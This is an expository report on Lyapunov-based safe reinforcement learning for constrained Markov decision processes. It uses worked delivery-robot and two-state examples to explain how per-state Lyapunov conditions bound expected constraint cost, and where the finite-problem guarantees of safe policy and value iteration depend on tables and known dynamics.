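# Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning: what is proved for finite problems and what is lost with large state and action spaces

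## Safety limits, decision processes and Lyapunov functions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. It usually aims to maximize a total reward or minimize a total cost. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a robot should find a fast route without damaging its hardware or hurting the people around it. Lyapunov-based methods, one family in this field, take a function that behaves like stored energy from the theory of mechanical stability. They use it to turn a limit on the harm of a whole run into a check at each state. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) develops this method for limits on expected total harm.

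### A robot, a canteen and a limit

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a lift to an office. Its situation at any moment is its *state*, and at the lift it has two *actions*: go through the corridor or go through the canteen. Leaving the lift takes one minute. The corridor is always empty and takes six more minutes. The canteen takes two more, and the robot then reaches the office nine times in ten. One time in ten it runs into the lunch queue, where it spends ten minutes and bumps into somebody once a minute. A state must include everything that helps predict what comes next, so the queue counts as ten states, one for each minute.

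A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the only real choice is at the lift. Minutes are the task cost and bumps are the constraint cost. For either cost, the policy's *value function* gives the expected total from each state to the end of the run, and one can compute it backwards. One bump remains in the last minute of the queue, and ten remain in the first. In the canteen the expected number is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

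That backward step has a name, the Bellman operator. Let h(x,a) be an immediate cost, P(x′|x,a) the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′, and V any function of states. Then

T_π,h[V](x) = Σ_a π(a|x) · [ h(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′) ].

This operator adds the current cost to the average of V at the next state. The value function of π is the only function that is zero at the end state and is left unchanged by the operator.

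States, actions, transition probabilities, a task cost c(x,a) and a starting state x0 make up a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a constraint cost d(x) and a limit d0. The problem is then to

minimise C_π(x0) subject to D_π(x0) ≤ d0,

where C_π is the expected total task cost and D_π, the constraint value, is the expected total constraint cost. A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*. Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within some fixed number of steps, as a time-out would ensure; the robot needs twelve at most. A discount on future costs can do the same job.

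Let the limit be half a bump per run.

| Policy at the lift | Expected minutes, C_π(x0) | Expected bumps, D_π(x0) | Chance of meeting the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the corridor | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Always the canteen | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| Toss a fair coin | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

The coin toss is the best feasible policy. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but a CMDP may not.

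### Three meanings of "safe"

In the coin-toss example, the robot touches nobody in nineteen runs out of twenty and hits ten people in the other. The average is half a bump per run, so the policy counts as "safe". *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) argues more generally that limits on an expectation do not directly control the probability of rare, high-cost events. Such limits still give some protection because constraint costs are never negative, so the chance of a total of k or more is at most d0/k (Markov's inequality). For ten bumps that is 0.5/10, or one run in twenty, so no policy within the limit can hit ten or more people more often than the coin toss does.

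Whether it is enough to limit the expected value depends on the harm. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery until it reaches a charger. A limit on expected energy use suits that case badly, because a car that uses 90% of its battery on an average trip can still strand its driver on a cold day.

Safety can also mean a bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state, which suits hazards such as a staircase, where the first fall is what matters. This probability is not directly a sum of per-state costs, because only the first visit should count and the state doesn't record whether one has happened. Chow and colleagues therefore add to the state x a bit s, which starts at 1. At each step the constraint cost is s if x lies in the hazardous set and 0 otherwise, and the next bit is s′ = s if x lies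 outside the set and 0 if it lies inside. (The bit must change after the cost is charged. One recursion in their appendix switches it off on arrival, which would make every cost zero, but the transition rule a few lines later is right.) The first visit costs 1 and later visits cost 0, so the total is 1 on runs that reach the hazard and 0 on all others. Its expectation is therefore the probability of reaching the hazard, and a limit on that probability becomes an ordinary CMDP limit over the pairs (x, s). The new problem has twice as many states, and it gives the agent no reason to leave the hazard after a first visit.

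One can avoid the memory bit by limiting the expected number of visits to unsafe states instead. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety limit and prove that this works. The probability of ever being in an unsafe state is at most the sum of the probabilities of being in one at each step, and that sum is the expected number of visits. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same implication for humanoid and aerial robots, and acknowledges that the converse does not hold, since a low probability of ever being unsafe does not guarantee a low expected number of visits. Limiting expected visits can therefore be much stricter than necessary and make the robot much slower. Suppose the office tolerates a 5% chance of meeting the queue. With the memory bit, the robot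 may take the canteen half the time and averages 5.5 minutes. If it must instead keep the expected number of minutes in the queue below 0.05, it may take the canteen only one time in twenty and averages 6.85 minutes.

Bounding the probability that the total harm exceeds a budget requires adding more than one bit to the state. Lu and Yi add the remaining budget, rounded to a grid, which gives a Bellman recursion for the violation probability.

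The third meaning is stability, a term from control engineering. A system is stable around a target if it stays near the target once it is near, and asymptotically stable if it also settles there. Stability and safety are different properties, since a drone can settle over its landing pad after hitting an obstacle on the way, and a robot that circles a building forever without touching anyone is safe without being stable. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, cover methods of both kinds and warn that many CMDP algorithms constrain an expected cost without guaranteeing that each trajectory stays inside a safe set. Unless stated otherwise, "safe" below means the weakest of these properties, D_π(x0) ≤ d0.

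### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A learning agent goes through many policies before it settles on one. If only the final policy has to meet the limit, the agent may do damage during training, which hardly matters in a simulator but does matter on a physical robot. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the stricter requirement precisely: the policy that the agent executes in every episode must meet the limit, even though the agent does not know the true dynamics. This requirement also applies only in expectation, so a single run may still exceed the limit.

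Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics, and they assume a prior model good enough to certify at least one. Chow and colleagues assume a *baseline policy*, π_B, that already meets the limit. In the delivery robot example, taking the corridor could be the baseline policy.

In the table of representative work by Wachi and colleagues, DOPE is the only online algorithm for the expected-total limit that has a safety guarantee during training. Several of the best-known algorithms have no safety guarantee at all. DOPE is a method for finite problems, and Vignola and colleagues write that such methods have strong guarantees but do not scale well to continuous problems.

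### A price on harm, or a linear program

Two methods for solving CMDPs are much older than the Lyapunov approach. The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of constraint cost and looks at

C_π(x0) + λ · (D_π(x0) − d0).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary decision process with immediate cost c + λd, and any standard algorithm can solve it. To find the right λ, one raises it when the current policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. Altman (1998) proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that under appropriate conditions there is no duality gap, meaning that the value of the problem at the best λ equals the value of the original constrained problem.

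An algorithm that searches for that value of λ by adjusting it up and down swings between policies that break the limit and policies that are needlessly slow. For the robot, the total to minimize is 4 + λ through the canteen and 7 through the corridor. If λ is below 3, the best policy always takes the canteen and has twice the permitted bumps, while any λ above 3 makes it always take the corridor and use none of the allowance. At exactly 3 the two routes tie, but so does every mixture of them, so λ does not single out the coin toss.

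Learning with neural networks softens these jumps but does not remove them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares the usual update of λ with integral control, which accumulates past errors and so responds late. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the penalty is first too small and then overshoots, so the policy alternates between violating the constraint and being too cautious. To damp this cycle, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added terms that react to the current error and its rate of change, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates and cancels disturbances. Damping makes violations smaller, but by itself it does not bound the constraint value of each policy produced during training. This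 is Chow and colleagues' main objection to the Lagrangian method, whose policy is safe only asymptotically.

The linear program avoids the swings. Its unknowns are the visit frequencies ρ(x,a), the expected number of times that a run takes action a in state x. The task cost, the sum of ρ(x,a)·c(x,a), and the constraint cost, the sum of ρ(x,a)·d(x), are both linear in these unknowns. Further linear equations make the agent leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as an entry. The solver minimises the task cost while keeping the constraint cost at or below d0, and the policy π(a|x) is then ρ(x,a) divided by the total for state x. If the robot takes the canteen with probability p, the program reduces to minimising 7 − 3p subject to p ≤ 0.5, which gives the coin toss, p = 0.5, directly.

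Solving the program produces no intermediate policies, so none can be unsafe. But the program requires the transition probabilities. An agent that does not know them has to collect data, and the program does not specify how to do that safely. The program also becomes harder to solve as the number of states and actions grows. With |X′| non-terminal states and |A| actions, Chow and colleagues count |X′||A| unknowns and 2|X′||A| + 1 constraints, and the computation an interior-point solver needs grows with the cube of |X′||A|. Their own test problem, a 25 × 25 grid with four moves, has about 2,500 unknowns, which is easy to solve. Adding a second vehicle to the same grid and controlling the two jointly gives 625² joint positions, 16 joint moves and about 6 million unknowns. If positions are continuous, no finite program of this form exists.

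The Lagrangian method scales but does not keep its intermediate policies safe, while the linear program is exact but does not scale. A method that scales better than the linear program and keeps intermediate policies safer than the Lagrangian method does needs a way to test a proposed policy with little computation before the agent runs it.

### The energy of a pendulum

Control theory has had a test roughly like this since 1892, when the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defended a thesis on the stability of motion. The test is appealing because it doesn't require a full solution. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) notes that finding the best controller for a nonlinear system is hard, and that often any controller guaranteed to do the task would be good enough.

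A pendulum with friction shows how it works. A Berkeley course sheet, *Discussion 2 Lyapunov Stability Solns*, writes its motion as θ̈ = −a sin θ − βθ̇, where θ is the angle from hanging straight down, a reflects gravity and length, and β > 0 is friction. No simple formula gives θ over time. The energy, however, is easy to write down:

V = ½θ̇² + a(1 − cos θ).

The energy V is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest and positive nearby. Its derivative along the motion is V̇ = θ̇θ̈ + a sin θ · θ̇ = −βθ̇², because the gravity terms cancel. This is never positive, so the energy cannot rise.

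If a = 10 and the pendulum is released from rest at 60 degrees, its energy is 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. Because the energy never rises, the pendulum can never swing past 60 degrees, which would take more energy than it started with, and its speed can never exceed √10, about 3.2 radians per second. Both bounds hold for all future time, yet they follow from an inequality about a single instant. A function like this energy, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and never rises along the motion, is called a Lyapunov function.

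The inequality alone does not prove that the pendulum comes to rest at the bottom, because V̇ is zero whenever the pendulum stands still. Kushwaha and Biron note that proving this usually requires an additional argument, named after LaSalle, about where the system could remain without losing energy.

Some reinforcement learning work uses Lyapunov functions for their original purpose, stability. In a CMDP, the function's value is instead an allowance for the constraint cost still to come. The inequality compares the allowance at one state with the cost there plus the expected allowance at the next state.

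### Tables and networks

We can rely on such an inequality only if it holds at every state. For the pendulum, algebra covers all angles and speeds at once. The delivery robot has thirteen states before the office, so we can check them one by one. The robot's problem is an example of the *tabular setting*, a finite problem in which every state and action has its own stored value, and the transition probabilities are known or the agent estimates them separately for each state-action pair. Changing one entry doesn't change the others, and a computer can check each inequality in turn.

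A larger table requires more data as well as more memory. For limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, Lu and Yi prove that any learner of the type they study needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Their own algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

For large problems, practitioners use *function approximation*, in which a neural network takes a description of the state, such as a camera image, and returns a value. They use it because the network can return values even for states the agent has never visited. But all states share the same weights, so correcting the value at one state shifts the values at others. The agent can also test its inequalities only at the states it has sampled, and the network's formula is far too complicated for the kind of algebra used in the pendulum example.

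Safety can sometimes be proved without a table of states and actions. Vignola and colleagues prove safety throughout learning, with high probability, for continuous states and actions, but they assume that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of a prior model, in a space of well-behaved functions. Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem whether a Lyapunov certificate (a function together with a check of its inequalities) stays valid under function approximation and when the agent meets states that differ from those it trained on. Chow and colleagues prove their safety guarantee for finite problems, then run algorithms of the same form with neural networks. Which parts of that guarantee need the table, and what could replace it?

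## How one inequality per state bounds the total cost

Chow and colleagues build their Lyapunov function around the baseline policy π_B. If no feasible baseline is known, one can find the policy with the lowest constraint value by solving an ordinary decision problem without a limit. If that policy exceeds the limit, no feasible policy exists.

### The function and the policies it permits

A Lyapunov function L for π_B is never negative, is zero at the terminal state and satisfies L(x0) ≤ d0. At every other state x it also satisfies

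d(x) + Σ_a π_B(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) ≤ L(x).

The left side is the Bellman operator for the baseline and the constraint cost, applied to L. The inequality requires L(x), the allowance at x, to be at least the constraint cost at x plus the average allowance at the next state. Such a function always exists because the baseline's own constraint value, D_πB, satisfies the inequality with equality.

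Now take a new policy π. The function L *permits* π at state x if the same inequality holds with π in place of π_B:

d(x) + Σ_a π(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · L(x′) ≤ L(x).

This is the Lyapunov condition. Checking it at x requires only the new action probabilities at x and the value of L at the possible next states. One can therefore choose the action probabilities separately at each state, and any combination of permitted choices is a permitted policy. Feasible policies in general can't be combined this way. If one feasible policy uses the whole limit on a shortcut early in the run and another uses it on a shortcut near the end, a policy that copies the first early on and the second later can incur twice the limit.

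### Why a permitted policy is feasible

Suppose L permits π at every non-terminal state, and let x_t be the state after t steps. At the start, the condition reads

L(x0) ≥ d(x0) + E[L(x1)].

The next state x1 is random, but the condition holds wherever the run lands, so L(x1) is at least d(x1) plus the expected value of L(x2). (If the run has already ended, all three are zero.) Substituting this into the first line gives

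L(x0) ≥ d(x0) + E[d(x1)] + E[L(x2)].

The same substitution works for L(x2), then for L(x3), and after n steps

L(x0) ≥ E[d(x0) + d(x1) + … + d(x_{n−1})] + E[L(x_n)].

Let T̄ be the maximum length of a run, and set n = T̄. The last term is then zero, because L is zero at the terminal state, and the sum of costs is the constraint value of π. Therefore

D_π(x0) ≤ L(x0) ≤ d0,

and π is feasible.

Starting the argument from another state x gives D_π(x) ≤ L(x). *SCPO* (2023), a later paper on safe policy optimisation, accordingly describes a Lyapunov function as an upper bound on the expected cumulative cost. However, a function can be an upper bound at every state and still fail the inequality, for instance if it is far above the constraint value at one state and only slightly above it at the state before.

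The chain of substitutions requires the condition to hold at every state that π can reach, but not at other states. Each line also uses the exact average over next states, which depends on the true transition probabilities.

The baseline's own inequality ensures that L permits π_B at every state, so the new policy always has at least one permitted choice, but the proof of the bound does not use this inequality. The bound also holds without a fixed maximum run length, which Chow and colleagues assume for every stationary policy (a policy whose action probabilities depend only on the state) because their proof uses the contraction property of the Bellman operator. Since L is never negative, we can drop the term E[L(x_n)], and the expected cost of the first n steps is then at most L(x0) for every n. For the same reason, a time-out that cuts a run short cannot raise its expected cost above L(x0).

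### Spending the unused part of the limit

The obvious choice, L = D_πB, is safe but very restrictive. For example, if the delivery robot's baseline is to take the corridor, the constraint value is 0 at the lift and in the corridor, and 1 in the canteen. If a new policy takes the canteen with probability p, the condition at the lift is p · 1 ≤ 0, so p must be 0 and the robot can only take the corridor, even though the limit is half a bump per run. In general, this L prevents the new policy from taking more risk than the baseline at any state, even if the baseline's cost is below the limit.

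To make that unused part available, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 to the constraint cost and let L be the expected total of both under the baseline:

L_ε(x) = E[ Σ_t ( d(x_t) + ε(x_t) ) | π_B, x ].

The sum runs until the end of the run. Nobody pays ε, and it serves only to raise the allowance. Since L_ε is a value function, it satisfies its own Bellman equation,

L_ε(x) = ε(x) + d(x) + Σ_a π_B(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · L_ε(x′),

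so ε(x) is exactly the slack in the baseline's inequality at x. Every Lyapunov function for π_B has this form, because one can read ε off as the slack.

The condition for the new policy becomes simpler if we define a value for each state and action,

Q_L(x,a) = d(x) + ε(x) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · L_ε(x′).

Averaged over the baseline's actions, Q_L is L_ε(x). Averaged over the new policy's actions, it is the left side of the Lyapunov condition plus ε(x). The condition therefore says that the average of Q_L under π, minus ε(x), is at most its average under π_B. Writing each average as a dot product over actions and rearranging gives

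(π(·|x) − π_B(·|x)) · Q_L(x,·) ≤ ε(x).

The terms d(x) and ε(x) inside Q_L do not depend on the action, so they cancel in the difference. The left side is then the amount by which the next state's average allowance under the new policy exceeds that under the baseline, and it can be at most ε(x). Because the inequality is linear in the probabilities π(a|x), finding the best permitted action probabilities at one state is a small linear program with one unknown per action.

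Slack costs something at the start of the run. Let ν(x) be the expected number of visits to x in a run of the baseline. Then L_ε(x0) = D_πB(x0) + Σ_x ν(x)·ε(x), and the requirement L_ε(x0) ≤ d0 becomes a budget:

Σ_x ν(x) · ε(x) ≤ d0 − D_πB(x0).

Any non-negative ε within this budget gives a set of safe policies. The choice of ε determines only how much the new policy can improve.

### The auxiliary cost that admits the optimum

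Chow and colleagues show that some auxiliary cost turns L_ε into the constraint value of an optimal policy π*. It is

ε(x) = Σ_a ( π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x) ) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · D_π*(x′),

the extra future cost that π* accepts at x compared with the baseline. (Their appendix subtracts the policies in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. The bound they derive concerns only the size of ε and survives.) Where both policies act alike, this ε is zero.

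It can also be negative, at states where the optimal policy is more careful than the baseline. The baseline fails the inequality at such a state, so D_π* is not a Lyapunov function for π_B in the sense defined above, although the lemma presents it as one. This matters if the baseline already uses the whole limit but takes its risks at the wrong states. The budget is then zero, ε must be zero at every state the baseline visits, and no Lyapunov function permits a policy that takes more risk at one of those states in exchange for less at another, however much time that would save.

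Computing the ideal ε requires knowing π*, which is what the agent is looking for. Chow and colleagues instead bound its size by

ε*(x) = 2 · T̄ · D_max · D_TV(x),

where D_max is the largest constraint cost of a single step and D_TV(x), the total variation distance, is half the sum over actions of |π*(a|x) − π_B(a|x)|. They prove that ε* itself admits an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to it. Among other things, D_TV(x) must be at most (d0 − D_πB(x0)) / (2·T̄²·D_max) at every state. For the robot, whose longest run has twelve steps, that is 0.5/288, or about 0.0017. The coin toss, which is the optimal policy, lies at a distance of 0.5 from the corridor baseline, nearly three hundred times too far. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but it offers no help in a case like this one.

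### A linear program for the auxiliary cost

Without π*, Chow and colleagues choose the largest auxiliary cost that the budget allows:

maximise Σ_x ε(x) subject to Σ_x ν(x)·ε(x) ≤ d0 − D_πB(x0) and ε(x) ≥ 0.

They reason that a larger ε permits a larger set of policies, which is more likely to contain an optimal one. Later work also uses the largest ε. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) expresses the hope that the set will then include an optimal policy, while *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) presents this choice as the way to ensure that it does.

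One can solve the program without a computer. A unit of ε adds the same amount to the objective at every state, but it uses up ν(x) of the budget. The best buy is therefore the state that the baseline visits least, and all the slack goes there:

ε(x̲) = (d0 − D_πB(x0)) / ν(x̲), and ε(x) = 0 elsewhere,

where x̲ is the least-visited state. If the baseline never visits some state, slack there is free and the program has no finite maximum. Chow and colleagues note that ε = 0 always satisfies the constraints, but this shows only that the program has admissible points. For the robot with the corridor baseline, the canteen and the queue are all free. Unlimited slack there makes the allowance needed in the canteen unlimited too, which bars the canteen.

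Chow and colleagues also give a simpler alternative, the same ε at every state. The visits to all states add up to the expected length of a run, E[T*], so the largest constant within the budget is

ε = (d0 − D_πB(x0)) / E[T*].

If E[T*] is expensive to compute, they suggest the upper bound T̄ in its place. That makes ε smaller, so it is still safe.

### Two states and a budget of 0.2

A small example, constructed for this report rather than taken from Chow and colleagues, tests whether a larger ε permits more. A run starts at state A, which has no constraint cost. The action "long" leads to state B with probability 0.1, and the action "short" leads there with probability 0.5. Otherwise the run ends. State B has a constraint cost of 1, and the run ends after it. The cost limit is 0.3. The baseline always takes "long", but "short" saves time, so the goal is to take "short" as often as allowed.

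If the policy takes "short" with probability p, its constraint value is 0.1 + 0.4p. The true optimum is therefore p = 0.5, where the constraint value equals the limit of 0.3. The baseline has a constraint value of 0.1, which leaves a budget of 0.2. It visits A once per run and B 0.1 times on average, so the budget constraint is ε(A) + 0.1·ε(B) ≤ 0.2.

The only real choice is at A. Moving from "long" to "short" with probability p raises the chance of reaching B by 0.4p, and B needs an allowance of L(B) = 1 + ε(B). The working form of the condition is then

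0.4 · p · (1 + ε(B)) ≤ ε(A).

| Where the slack goes | ε(A) | ε(B) | Σε | L(B) | Largest permitted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B, the solution of the linear program | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Constant, budget divided by E[T*] = 1.1 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.364 | 1.182 | 0.385 |
| Constant, budget divided by T̄ = 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.227 |
| All on A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The linear program's solution has the largest total slack but permits only the baseline policy. Putting all the slack on A gives a tenth of that total and permits the optimal policy. This allocation is also the ideal auxiliary cost from the previous formula. The optimal policy reaches B with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, and B costs 1, so ε(A) = 0.2 and ε(B) = 0.

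Increasing ε at one state, without reducing it anywhere, can make the condition at another state stricter. If L stayed fixed, a larger ε would permit more, because ε(x) is on the right side of the condition. But slack at B also raises L(B), which increases the cost of moving to B in the condition at A. With ε(A) = 0.1 and ε(B) = 0, the largest permitted p is 0.25. Using the other half of the budget to set ε(B) = 1 lowers it to 0.125.

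Slack is useful only where the agent has a choice. It has none at B, but the linear program puts the slack there only because the baseline rarely visits B. In a larger problem, the least-visited state may well be irrelevant to the task. A constant ε also wastes part of the budget, but it always gives some slack to the states where the agent has a choice. For the delivery robot, a constant ε of 0.25 lets it choose the canteen one time in five, compared with one time in two at the optimum.

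The agent can recover much of the waste by repeating the step with the new policy as the baseline, as Chow and colleagues' algorithms for finite problems do. With p = 0.385, the constraint value is 0.254 and the remaining budget is 0.046. The expected run length is now 1.254, so the new constant is 0.037 and L(B) is 1.037. The chance of reaching B, multiplied by L(B), must stay within 0.3, so p can now be as high as about 0.473. A third round raises this to 0.494. In this example, every round closes 77% of the remaining gap to the limit, and none of the policies exceeds it. Repetition does not help with the solution of the linear program, because that solution permits only the baseline policy and the next round starts from the same place.

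All these figures use the exact L(B). With a learned estimate that was too low, the same condition could permit "short" too often.

### Other ways to split the limit

Chow and colleagues compare their method with two older ways of turning a limit on the total into conditions on single states. Both replace the limit with a stricter one, called a surrogate. The step-wise surrogate, which they credit to El Chamie, Yu and Açıkmeşe, divides the limit equally among the steps. At every state, the expected constraint cost of the next state may be at most d0/T̄:

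Σ_a π(a|x) Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · d(x′) ≤ d0/T̄.

If the starting state has zero cost and no run lasts longer than T̄ steps, the total cost cannot exceed d0. In the A–B example, T̄ is 2, so the chance of reaching B can be at most 0.15 and p can be at most 0.125. The surrogate also allots 0.15 to the step out of B, even though no cost can follow, and it cannot transfer this unused share to A.

It works less well for the delivery robot. A limit of half a bump over twelve steps allows about 0.042 per step. In the queue, a bump in the next minute is certain, so no policy satisfies the condition there. The surrogate problem then has no solution, even though the robot can avoid bumping anyone by taking the corridor. If the condition applied only to states that the policy reaches, the corridor would satisfy it, but the canteen would still violate it because the chance of a bump there in the next minute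 is 10%.

The super-martingale surrogate keeps a running value instead of a fixed share per step. It goes back to Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. In Chow and colleagues' version for costs, a policy π has a value V that is zero at the terminal state and elsewhere satisfies

V(x) = Σ_a π(a|x) · max{ d0, d(x) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · V(x′) }.

This V is never below the true constraint value, so π is feasible whenever V(x0) ≤ d0. In the A–B example, V(B) is 1. At A, "long" contributes max{0.3, 0.1} = 0.3 and "short" contributes max{0.3, 0.5} = 0.5, so V(A) = 0.3 + 0.2p. Only p = 0 passes this test. The surrogate raises any value below the limit to the limit before averaging over actions, so the low risk of "long" cannot offset the high risk of "short" when a policy randomises between them.

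The original construction was designed for the opposite kind of constraint, in which total reward must reach a minimum R. In Gábor and colleagues' example, a donkey must eat enough to stay alive while as few plates of food as possible get stolen. Their method caps values at R. Without randomness, capping at every step gives the same result as capping the total, because min(R, r + min(R, s)) equals min(R, r + s) for any non-negative rewards r and s. Once the donkey has enough food, more makes no difference. The corresponding identity fails for costs with a floor at d0. Suppose the limit is 3 and a run brings exactly two bumps. The last state gets the value max{3, 1} = 3 and the one before it gets max{3, 1 + 3} = 4, so the surrogate rejects a run whose total cost is certain to be 2. Even for rewards, Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may lose the optimal solutions when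 outcomes are random.

In Chow and colleagues' planning experiments on a grid with obstacles, the surrogate methods produced feasible policies that barely improved on the cautious starting policy, which fits these calculations. But a Lyapunov function does not always permit more than a surrogate. In the A–B example, the step-wise surrogate allows "short" one time in eight, while the Lyapunov function from the linear program never allows it.

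*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) proposes a more recent alternative, which estimates the expected cost a policy has already incurred when it reaches a state. Its condition adds this to the expected future cost, counting the current state's cost only once, and requires the total to stay within d0 at every state. At A this gives 0.1 + 0.4p ≤ 0.3, which simplifies to the correct bound, p ≤ 0.5. But a run that has reached B costs 1 whatever the agent does, so the condition at B fails for every policy. A Lyapunov function avoids this problem because only L(x0) must stay below the limit. L(B) may be far above it, since the average at A already accounts for how rarely a run reaches B.

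The backward method also needs small policy changes. Satija and colleagues prove that the new policy is feasible if, at every state, its total variation distance from the old one is at most (d0 − D_πB(x0)) / (2·T²·D_max), where T is the horizon. The same expression appears in Chow and colleagues' closeness condition, and it equals 0.025 for two steps in the A–B example. The restriction is needed because the forward and backward values describe the old policy and become inaccurate when the policy changes at many states at once. The Lyapunov proof doesn't need it because it compares the new policy with a fixed function L, which need not be the value function of any policy under the original costs.

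In return, Satija and colleagues avoid the linear program for ε. They remark that the heuristics that can replace it in the Lyapunov method sacrifice theoretical guarantees. But for a finite problem with known transition probabilities, the constant ε does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the proof holds for every non-negative ε within the budget.

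## Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration on finite problems

A single update can leave part of the limit unused, so Chow and colleagues repeat the update, using each new policy as the next baseline. They give two such algorithms, safe policy iteration and safe value iteration, for finite problems with known transition probabilities.

### One round of safe policy iteration

Policy iteration is a standard method for ordinary decision processes. It computes the value function of the current policy, picks at each state the action that would be best if the current policy took over from the next step, and repeats. The safe version starts from a feasible policy π_0 and uses a Lyapunov function to restrict the choice of actions. Round k has three steps:

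1. Take π_k as the baseline. Compute its constraint value D_πk, choose an auxiliary cost ε_k within the remaining budget, and compute the Lyapunov function L_k from them.
2. Compute the expected task cost of π_k from every state, V_k = C_πk.
3. At every state x, choose the action probabilities π_{k+1}(·|x) that minimise Σ_a π(a|x) · [ c(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · V_k(x′) ], subject to (π(·|x) − π_k(·|x)) · Q_L(x,·) ≤ ε_k(x).

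The first two steps solve systems of linear equations with one unknown per state. Step 3 solves a separate small linear program at each state. Each program has an optimal solution that mixes at most two actions, because the Lyapunov condition is the only constraint on the probabilities besides being non-negative and adding up to one.

### Why each policy is feasible and no slower

Suppose π_k is feasible. Then it has a Lyapunov function L_k that permits π_k itself, so each of the small linear programs has a solution. Together the solutions form a policy π_{k+1} that L_k permits everywhere, so π_{k+1} is feasible by the argument of the previous section. By induction, if π_0 is feasible, so is every later policy. Chow and colleagues call this property consistent feasibility.

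The proof of improvement has the same structure. Because π_k is one of the candidates in step 3, the minimiser does at least as well:

Σ_a π_{k+1}(a|x) · [ c(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · V_k(x′) ] ≤ V_k(x).

This is the Lyapunov condition with the task cost in place of the constraint cost and V_k in place of L. Substituting it into itself n times gives

V_k(x) ≥ E[ c(x_0,a_0) + … + c(x_{n−1},a_{n−1}) ] + E[V_k(x_n)],

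where the run starts at x and follows π_{k+1}. Once the run has ended the last term is zero, and the inequality becomes C_πk+1(x) ≤ C_πk(x). The new policy is at least as fast as the old one from every state, not only from the start.

The bound on the constraint cost holds even if some runs never end, but the search for a fast policy requires every policy to end its runs. If waiting at the lift added no minutes to the robot's cost, waiting there forever would have a total cost of zero and no parcel would arrive. *SSP Weak Conditions*, a paper on reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost, shows that in such cases value and policy iteration may not converge to the optimal cost, and that a policy that never reaches the goal may have a lower expected cost than all those that do.

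### What convergence requires

The task costs never rise from one round to the next and can't drop below the lowest cost achievable without the safety limit, so they converge. The policies might not converge, because the algorithm may switch forever between two actions that are equally good at some state. Each switch also changes the next Lyapunov function.

Chow and colleagues remove the ties with regularisers, small extra terms that give each optimisation a single solution. They add a strictly concave term to the program for ε and a strictly convex one to the choice of action probabilities. Their example is entropy, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. The regularisers preserve feasibility because they change only the objectives, not the constraints.

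Monotonic improvement no longer holds exactly, because the minimiser can now have a slightly higher task cost if it spreads its actions more evenly. With an entropy weight of 0.001, four actions and runs of up to 200 steps, one round could raise the expected cost by up to 0.001 × ln 4 × 200, or about 0.28 moves. This increase is harmless in practice, but it means the two properties don't hold together exactly as stated.

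The convergence proof also assumes that the costs stop changing after some round, which may never happen. In the A–B example with a constant ε, every round closes 77% of the remaining gap, so the policies converge but never stop changing.

### Safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration computes the full task cost of each policy before it changes the policy. Value iteration saves that work by updating a running estimate instead. In the safe version, Q_k(x,a) is the current estimate of the task cost of taking action a in state x and continuing well afterwards. One round computes

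Q_{k+1}(x,a) = c(x,a) + Σ_x′ P(x′|x,a) · min_π Σ_a′ π(a′|x′) · Q_k(x′,a′),

where the minimum covers only the action probabilities that the current Lyapunov function permits at x′. The probabilities that attain the minimum form the policy π_k, and the algorithm builds the next Lyapunov function from π_k as its baseline.

Safe value iteration avoids full policy evaluation only for the task cost. It still has to compute the constraint value of π_k in full to build a valid Lyapunov function. It also needs a feasible policy to start from, although the printed algorithm lists only an initial Q-function and an initial Lyapunov function with ε = 0 among its inputs. That Lyapunov function is the constraint value of some baseline policy, which has to meet the constraint limit.

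The feasibility proof is the same as before and does not use the estimates Q_k. If these estimates are badly wrong, the policy is slow but still feasible, because what is permitted depends only on the Lyapunov function. An error in the constraint value, however, can make the policy infeasible.

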